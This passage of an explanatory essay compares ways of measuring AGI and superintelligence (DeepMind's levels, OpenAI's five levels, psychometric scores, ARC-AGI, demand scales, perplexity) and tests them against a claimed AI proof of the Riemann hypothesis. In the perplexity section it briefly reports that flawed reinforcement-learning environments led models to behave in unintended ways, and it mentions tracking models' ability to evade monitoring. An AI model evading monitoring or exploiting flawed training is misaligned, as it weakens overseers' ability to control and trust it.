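| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
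| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels harder to reach than they look. If one adult in a hundred can program, a system must program better than 99.5% of all adults to match the median programmer.

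A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people have meant by AGI. They call a general system at Level 5 an artificial superintelligence, and add that it might also do things no human can, such as communicating with animals.

One principle in "Levels of AGI" is to judge systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. A system doesn't have to be conscious or think like a person, so the grid doesn't need the theory of consciousness that Aliman demands. The grid's treatment of calculators conflicts with this principle. A calculator multiplies better than 100% of humans, which should put it at Level 5 in the narrow column, but the grid puts it at Level 0 because it isn't AI. This avoids calling a calculator superhuman, but it does so by considering how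 the machine works, which the principle was supposed to rule out.

The top level is also less demanding than Bostrom's definition, because it doesn't specify how far a system must surpass people. A system slightly better than the best person at every task would be at Level 5, and so would one a thousand times better. Aliman and Kester write that only Level 5 meets even one of their three criteria, apparently the one that takes all of present-day civilization as the baseline. This reading is generous, because Morris and colleagues describe performance "that no human can match", which compares the system with individuals and not with everyone working together.

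### Which tasks decide the level

Aliman and Kester also object that the grid has no clearly specified tasks or evaluation procedures. Morris and colleagues had already acknowledged this, leaving open which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some are compulsory. They ask for good performance on "most" tasks in one place, and elsewhere expect the required share to be "a very high percentage". They argue that nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do, so testers would have to keep adding tasks. That is reasonable, but until somebody writes a first list, two people can put the same system at different levels.

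Some of the same researchers later worked through an example. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, study "jaggedness", the tendency of AI models to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. For each task they calculate

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how much people differ. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils, people averaged 6.24 points out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25, so its z is 2.29. If the human scores follow a bell curve, that is about the 98.9th percentile, just short of Virtuoso. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 75%. That is about the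 68th percentile, which is only Competent. The previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was Expert at the contest and below Competent at the puzzles.

These tests also limit how high any system can be rated. By the same arithmetic, a perfect score would be around the 99.4th percentile in the contest and the 94th in the puzzles, so even a perfect score on the puzzles couldn't place a system above Expert.

Both Gemini models are now old. Claude Fable 5.2 is current, and the Remote Labor Index compares it with professional freelancers, who are skilled adults in the sense the grid requires. Suppose a tester uses the index's 23 categories of work as the task list. Since equally good freelancers would each win about half the time, the tester counts Fable 5.2 as Competent in a category if it succeeds on half of the projects there. Its overall score of 41.3% doesn't show how the successes were distributed.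 If the categories were equal in size, either of these invented breakdowns would produce it:

- Fable 5.2 succeeds on 55% of projects in 15 categories and about 16% in the other eight. It is Competent in most categories, so it is a Competent AGI.
- Fable 5.2 succeeds on 70% of projects in ten categories and about 19% in the other 13. It is Competent in fewer than half, so it is an Emerging AGI.

If the tester required 90% of the categories, Fable 5.2 would be an Emerging AGI in both cases. The result also depends on which tasks are on the list. Dropping music transcription but keeping programming would probably raise the level. Adding tutoring, or tasks that require a system to notice when it should ask for help, might lower it. Morris and colleagues want help-seeking tasks on the list, but the index has none, because the freelancer's brief is complete and there is no client to ask. On this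 evidence Fable 5.2 is an Emerging AGI or a weak Competent one, and it is hard to think of a fair list that would put it at Level 5.

Having only two columns causes a separate problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure AI agents, reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that DeepMind treats generality as a yes-or-no property. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes five degrees instead. A system that outdid everyone in law, medicine and programming but failed at everything else would fit badly in either column. More columns would help describe it, but somebody would still have to decide how to count the tasks.

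### DeepMind's comparison with a human sample

DeepMind has since proposed a procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing one's own abilities and limits) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

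Testers first give the system several kinds of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

This largely answers the complaint about procedures, but most of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build more tests on Kaggle, a data-science competition website.

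The human sample is also less demanding than in the 2023 grid. It represents adults who have at least finished secondary school, whether or not they are skilled at the task. This suits testing whether a system can do what ordinary people can, but it makes superintelligence harder to recognize. A system could outscore everyone in a random sample of 1,000 people even if one adult in a thousand, or millions of people worldwide, were still better. Burnell and colleagues say that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. They considered requiring it to match the best person in the sample, but the best score is hard to estimate because another 1,000 people might include someone much better.

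### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*. Axios' *OpenAI nears “reasoning”-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of a document that Bloomberg reproduced. Level 1 is chatbots that use conversational language, Level 2 is "reasoners" with human-level problem-solving, Level 3 is agents that can take actions, Level 4 is innovators that can aid in invention, and Level 5 is AI that can do the work of an organization. At the time, OpenAI thought it was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

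The news site PYMNTS adds that a reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and that an agent can act for a user for several days. But "several days" is ambiguous. If it means how long the system runs, a program that checks a website every hour for a week might qualify. If it means how long the work would take a person, METR's time horizons suggest that the best public models can complete tasks nearly that long, though only half the time.

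The meaning of Level 4 depends heavily on the verb used to define it. In Axios' wording, an innovator can "aid in invention", which ordinary tools such as microscopes also do. PYMNTS' wording is "develop innovations", which suggests that the AI makes the invention itself. The organization in Level 5 could be a village bakery or Toyota. One capable person could do the bakery's tasks, but Toyota employs hundreds of thousands of people, so only doing Toyota's work would be a plausible sign of superintelligence.

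A system doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. AlphaFold has helped biologists make discoveries, which satisfies the weaker wording of Level 4, but it can't hold a conversation.

It isn't clear where AGI falls on OpenAI's five-level scale. Goldman raised this problem in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024), the day after Bloomberg's report, because OpenAI had long defined AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The question came up again when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The five levels would not have helped users much with that decision. Quartz reported that the levels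 were also provisional, and that OpenAI's leaders could change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board. That may be harmless in a tool for explaining the company's plans to its staff, but a company shouldn't control a public standard that it profits from meeting.

Aliman and Kester reject the scale for a more basic reason. They hold that algorithms have no agency and can't make creative leaps, so they call Level 3 "ill-conceived" and Level 4 "misleading". If they are right, no result could place a system at Level 4, and testing for it would be pointless. But Claude's chain of theta lifts looks like an innovation by most ordinary standards, so it seems better to leave open whether a system can reach Level 4 and to define the level properly.

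### The psychometric score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the tests that psychologists use on people. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who later objected to the way people described the Riemann proof.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their scale on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Over about a century, psychologists gave large numbers of people many different tests and looked for scores that rose and fell together. For example, people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests draw on a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, then broad abilities such as reasoning, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One version lists 16 broad abilities.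 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
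| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's score is the sum of scores for narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 got half the points for induction and none for adaptation. Testers can measure adaptation with a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer the sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

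The scores are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times, but people still use them. *A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, takes its figures for a frontier model from the same 2025 table.

The zero for long-term memory storage shows why the total can mislead. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for memory storage would score 90%, yet it couldn't recall what a colleague had told it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this problem and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%.

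Publishing the profile deals with the averaging problem but doesn't settle what should count as an ability. Many systems make up for poor memory by rereading a long record of earlier work every time they answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength compensates for a weakness, and give no credit for it as long-term memory. Rereading should count under DeepMind's principle of ignoring how a system works, if the answers are just as good. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that require weeks of accumulated context. Testers could check this by giving a system a month-long project and asking it on the last day about decisions made on the first.

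Tests made for people may also fail to measure the same abilities in machines. The theory groups abilities by how they vary together in humans, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, a combination that would be very unusual in a person. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that such tests might not be valid for computers. Testing the domains separately reveals this odd combination, but it doesn't show which real jobs the system can do.

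Burnell and colleagues also criticize earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking a robust comparison with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and let graders judge whether a system can do them, without first giving the whole set to a sample of adults. They concede that 100% represents somebody who has mastered every domain, which is more than a college degree requires. If an educated adult had an 80% chance of full marks in each domain, and the domains were independent, only about 11% of such adults would score 100%. The real share would be higher because people who are strong in one domain tend to be strong in others, but many well-educated adults would probably still fall short of the score meant to show that a machine matches a well-educated adult.

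The score can't exceed that adult's level. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit. They treat superintelligence as a separate concept, using Bostrom's definition, and offer no scale for it.

### The requirements and the November claim

| Framework | Tasks and baseline explicit | Range above the best humans | Hard to fake | Repeatable by outsiders | Can support or count against superintelligence |
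|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's grid, 2023 | baseline mostly, tasks no | one level | depends on the tests | only with an agreed task list | both, once there are tasks |
| DeepMind's profile, 2026 | mostly, but many tests are missing | no | yes, if the tests stay secret and auditors check them | in part | mainly against |
| OpenAI's levels | no | unclear | no | no | neither |
| Psychometric score | mostly | no | partly, if graders use new questions | yes, though graders may disagree | mainly against |

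The psychometric score is the easiest for outsiders to use now, because anyone with access to a model can grade that model. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions or write similar ones to guard against contamination. DeepMind's grid is the only one with an explicit level for superintelligence, but it needs a task list before anyone can use it to rule on a claim.

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that competing definitions can classify the same system differently, but none of these frameworks supports the November claim. On DeepMind's grid, the Riemann proof is at most evidence of superhuman narrow performance, and only if Claude deserves most of the credit. A general system's level depends on how well it does most tasks, and Fable 5.2's freelance work is far from Level 5. Unless the version of Claude that worked on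 the proof was far better at ordinary work than Fable 5.2, it does not qualify as superintelligent on the grid.

OpenAI's levels don't settle whether Claude is superintelligent. Claude reached Level 4 if aiding in invention is enough, and may have reached it under the stronger wording too, depending on how much Alpöge contributed. Reaching Level 4 under either wording wouldn't imply superintelligence, and proving one theorem isn't the work of an organization.

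The mathematics score on the psychometric scale was already at its maximum, so the proof can't raise it, and testers would have to look at the other nine domains. They could start with memory by asking that version of Claude, a month later and without its notes, which approaches to the proof had failed. Alpöge could presumably answer. If Claude couldn't, this would count against the claim, though perhaps not decisively, because Bostrom's "virtually all domains" allows for an exception. But memory would be a large exception, since most long projects depend on remembering what has been tried.

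## Measures that need no human pass mark

A psychometric score that stops at the level of a well-educated adult can't show how far a system exceeds that level. Some researchers have therefore looked for scales with no human level built in. They have measured how much reward an agent can earn in any possible environment, how efficiently a system learns, how demanding a task it can handle, and how well it predicts text. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies use text prediction to set limits on how capable their models become.

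### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

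Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, each of which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

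Suppose there were only three environments, each with two buttons. In the first, the left button always gives a reward. In the second, the buttons take turns giving one. In the third, the rewarded button is chosen at random each time, and a light shows which it is. The shortest programs for these environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, though real ones would be far longer. Agent A always presses the left button. Agent B experiments until it finds the pattern, so it loses some reward at the start.

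| Environment | Weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Buttons take turns | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Light shows the button | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Υ** | | **0.69** | **0.73** |

B is slightly more intelligent, and a perfect agent would score 0.875.

The lengths of the programs depend on the language they are written in, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In another language the three programs might take 1, 4 and 5 bits. The weights would then be 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32, A would score 0.55 and B 0.52, and A, which can't learn anything, would count as the more intelligent agent. Program lengths in two languages can differ by no more than the length of a program that translates between them, but a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent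 a computer could run, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, even after choosing the machine. Showing that a program is the shortest one for an environment would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which. Υ also covers infinitely many environments.

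José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has worked on versions that people can use. In 2010 he and David Dowe proposed a test that measures complexity as a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, which makes it computable. The test uses a sample of environments and gets harder or easier depending on how the agent does. The examiner can stop it at any time and get a score. A year later he and several colleagues gave a simple version to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, and the two did about equally well. Since nobody thinks Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, that version had poor construct validity.

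The proof behind the November claim would add almost nothing to a universal intelligence score. An environment that rewarded only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a program that could check proofs. Even if that program took only 1,000 bits, the environment's weight would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one part in 10³⁰¹. Claude's score would rise noticeably only if whatever helped it with the proof also helped it in a great many simpler environments. Testing that would require a large sample of environments, and the proof would not help.

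### Learning from three examples

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy almost any amount of it with more training. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Simplified, his formula for a single task is

intelligence = skill gained × difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience)

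and a system's overall intelligence is an average over many tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent. Chollet defines the terms by the lengths of programs, so his full formula is also impossible to compute exactly.

His practical substitute is a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair comes from the first by a rule that the solver has to work out, such as "keep only the largest shape and turn it red". The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell correct. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles should help little.

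The test takes efficiency into account by giving only a few examples of each puzzle and by considering the cost of solving it. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of one set of puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. By Chollet's standard the second result isn't clearly better. The organizers now report the cost per puzzle next to the score, and their competition limits how much computing an entry may use.

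Scores have risen quickly. In the 2025 competition, which used a harder second version of the test, the best entry solved 24% of the secret puzzles, as Aguilera Briones reports. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a commercial model that didn't have to meet the competition's limits, reached about 85% on that version in February 2026. A third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The leading models of the time scored below 1%, but they predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so those scores are a poor guide to current models.

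People are still the standard for all of this. The organizers kept a puzzle in the second version only if at least two people solved it within two tries, although the average tester solved only about 60% of the puzzles. A score of 100% therefore means solving everything that a few members of the public could solve. In the third version, the organizers compare the number of moves a system makes with a good human player's. A system that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. At launch, a system that needed only five moves got no more credit than the person. If the organizers removed that limit, the test would measure learning that is more efficient than a human's.

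Chollet's definition leaves the November claim undecided. To calculate how efficiently Claude learned to prove the theorem, a tester would need to know how much relevant mathematics it had read and how much computing it used, and no human has proved the theorem to provide a comparison. Researchers could test the same version of Claude on the newest ARC-AGI games. If it needed ten times as many moves as a person, it would be hard to call it superintelligent, since most domains involve learning unfamiliar things.

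### How demanding a question is

Burden argues that the purpose of evaluating a system is to predict what it will do in situations nobody tested. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for an equivalent of Burden's maze sizes for ordinary questions. They wrote 18 scoring guides, each for one kind of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. Each guide describes levels from 0 to 5, and level 5 has no upper limit. A language model used the guides to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers then gave the questions to 15 models.

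To measure a system's ability, a tester plots its success rate against the level of demand and finds the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a system correctly answers 95% of questions that make a level 2 demand on reasoning, 80% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5. Its reasoning ability is then 4. The tester has to set aside questions that are hard for other reasons, or a failure of knowledge might look like a failure of reasoning.

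As with the mazes, the mix of questions doesn't affect the measured ability. This system would get about 73% right if half the questions were at level 2 and half at level 4, and about 86% if four-fifths were at level 2 and the rest at level 4. Its ability would be 4 in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues predicted whether leading models would answer a particular question correctly, and their predictions were right about 88% of the time, including on questions from tests they had not used before. This is less impressive for a model that usually succeeds, because if a model gets 75% of questions right, always predicting success would be right 75% of the time. But their method also did better than other automatic predictors, particularly on unfamiliar tests.

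Testing combinations of demands is a harder problem. With 18 kinds of demand and six levels each, there are about 100 trillion combinations, and 16,000 questions can cover very few of them. Burden calls this a version of the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can differ. A system might handle difficult reasoning and difficult social judgment separately but fail when a task requires both.

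The Riemann hypothesis would rank high on the scale for reasoning, but it is unclear how high. Raters can describe what a solved problem demanded, but they have to guess for an open one, and many people guessed badly about this one. After a proof, raters would be tempted to say that the problem was never that demanding. If they did this every time a machine succeeded, no machine could ever get a high score.

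A single success also can't establish the difficulty level at which a system succeeds half the time. If Claude tried 100 problems as demanding as the Riemann hypothesis and solved one, its ability would be well below that level. Anthropic has already reported one failed attempt at the same problem. Supporting the November claim would require a record of all the attempts, with Alpöge's help removed or measured, and similar results on the other 17 scales.

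### Perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To test it, developers take text it has not seen and look up the probability that it gave to each token that really did come next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Developers also call log-perplexity the loss. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

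*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 10%, then gives "like" 40% and "chocolate" 2%. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.91, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 2.38. The perplexity is e^2.38, or about 11, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely words each time. A better model that gave "chocolate" 8% instead would have a log-perplexity of 1.92 and a perplexity of about 7.

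Prediction can serve as a measure of intelligence because it helps to know who did it when predicting the last line of a detective story, and to know what a program is for when predicting its next line. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data. He published OpenAI's own figures with the argument, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

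These numbers look close because they are averages per token. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the real text a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times as high as a model at 0.99 does.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI used only a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

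### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI in some specified way, such as by finding a successor to reading the reasoning that models write down. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If log-perplexity kept falling at the 2026 rate, it would go from 0.76 to the middle of that range in just over five months.

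OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

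Perplexity is a strange choice for a limit "relative to people", because machines overtook people at predicting text years ago. In 2022, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people play a next-word guessing game and found that the players did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. If lower perplexity than humans meant superintelligence, it would have arrived around 2020. Altman and Brockman presumably mean that lower perplexity goes with other abilities, and people would have to compare those abilities instead.

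Companies can't compare their figures directly either. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models give a sentence the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 12. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 0.8, though they predict the sentence equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this. Every company would also have to use the same text, because some text is easier to predict, and an outsider would have to keep that text secret.

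### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

The most important is that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems and gets rewards for doing well. Perplexity measures only the first stage. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's own capability scores for the same models, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

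| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning seems to account for most of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, but it barely changed log-perplexity. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but has a lower capability score, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

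The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. A model therefore gets more credit for succeeding where most others fail. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses results from about 300 models on hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the scores. Still, only a very large error could hide a 22-point gap between models with the same loss, and Mowshowitz independently makes a similar point. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, though GPT-5.2 was plainly much more capable.

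Kaplan's second objection is that a limit would be easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. For example, it might leave one programming language out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards. Someone who wanted to show that a model was superintelligent would instead cheat by making the loss look better, training the model on text like the test. A secret test would make that harder, but it couldn't stop a company from making its model look worse.

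The third safety-related objection is that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is a good reason to limit more than pretraining, but it doesn't affect whether perplexity measures ability.

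Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had already mentioned "other measurements", so their views are closer than the headlines suggested. They disagree mainly about whether surprising new abilities come mostly from better prediction. The figures for o1 and o3 suggest that these abilities often have other sources, but the jump in mathematics at about 0.76 suggests that better prediction is sometimes the main one, though reinforcement learning probably improved in the same period.

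Anthropic also published its own loss curve, from the first Claude onwards. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out three unreleased models on the curve, from August, September and November 2026. The November model's loss is much lower than its predecessors', and its capability score is well above Claude Fable 5.2's. Because Anthropic uses its own text and units, nobody can tell from the curve whether any of the three has reached OpenAI's 0.76.

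Measuring perplexity can't settle the November claim. If Anthropic published the perplexity of the version of Claude that Alpöge used, a low value would be some evidence that the model was broadly capable, since models that predict text better tend to be better at many things. It would not show whether the model could do a freelancer's work or remember last month's decisions. A high value would be no evidence against the claim, because reinforcement learning might have compensated for the weaker prediction.

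### Where superintelligence would begin

The four scales need no human standard, but to apply Bostrom's definition with them, a tester has to know where people fall on the scale and how large a lead over them is enough. Similarly, doctors had to take the temperatures of many healthy people before they could say what thermometer reading counts as a fever.

Nobody knows a person's universal intelligence. If it were 0.80 in the toy case, a perfect agent would lead by only 0.075, and that number alone would not show whether the advantage was trivial or enormous. Human scores are available for ARC-AGI, but no score can exceed 100%. If the organizers removed the limit on credit for efficiency, they would still have to decide whether a superintelligence should need half as many moves as a person or a hundredth as many.

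Nobody knows which capabilities a given perplexity score corresponds to until a model reaches it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.7 is an extrapolation, and he writes that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. The lowest possible score is also above zero, because even a perfect predictor can't know the result of a coin toss that a text is about to report. Nobody knows how close current models are to that minimum.

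| Measure | Tasks and baseline explicit | Range above the best humans | Hard to fake | Repeatable by outsiders | Can come out either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | tasks in theory, baseline no | yes | nobody can compute it | only in simplified versions | not without a human score |
| ARC-AGI | yes | very little | yes, with secret puzzles | partly | mainly against |
| Demand scales | tasks yes, baseline no | yes, if raters can judge the tasks | only with new questions | yes, with access to the model | yes, once people have been measured |
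| Perplexity | text yes, baseline no | yes | no, while companies test themselves | no, while the text is private | no |

The demand scales come closest to giving a usable number. A tester could give the same rated questions to the best human teams and find, for each of the 18 scales, the level at which they succeed half the time. If the best teams reached level 6 in reasoning, the tester could announce in advance that a superintelligence must reach level 8 there and be two levels ahead on at least 16 of the other scales. Both figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but people could argue about them before seeing any results. Writing level 8 questions would be harder than choosing the figures, because the best human teams would fail most of them and somebody would have to know the answers.

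## Aliman and Kester's test against the whole of humanity

It is hard to write test questions that the best human teams can't answer, but science already has plenty of questions that no one has been able to answer. Aliman and Kester want to test any supposed superintelligence on those. To pass, a system would have to produce several new theories, each important enough to change what civilization can do, faster than all of humanity working together. They also believe that no algorithm can ever pass, but one can accept the test without sharing that belief.

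### Knowledge as a cosmos

Aliman describes knowledge in terms borrowed from cosmology. The history of gravity, which is not her own example, illustrates them well.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory blockchain | a chain of the best current explanations, each building on earlier ones | Newton's laws and the planetary orbits derived from them |
| Epistemic matter | the best current theories, plus the open questions people know about | Newton's theory, and the question of why Uranus strayed from its predicted path |
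| Epistemic dark matter | new information that fits the known theories but is still hidden | Neptune, before anyone had seen it |
| Epistemic dark energy | new information that conflicts with the known theories and explains nothing | a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit |
| Epistemic tunnelling | a leap to a new and better theory | Einstein's general relativity |

In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Aliman would call this mining dark matter. In 1859 Le Verrier reported the drift in Mercury's orbit and again suspected a hidden planet, but nobody found one. Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier could not have known in advance that mining would solve the first puzzle but the second would need a leap to a new theory.

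Epistemic dark energy is an odd category because it covers nonsense as well as clues. For example, it includes a chatbot's false statement about Mercury, since the statement conflicts with the known theories and explains nothing.

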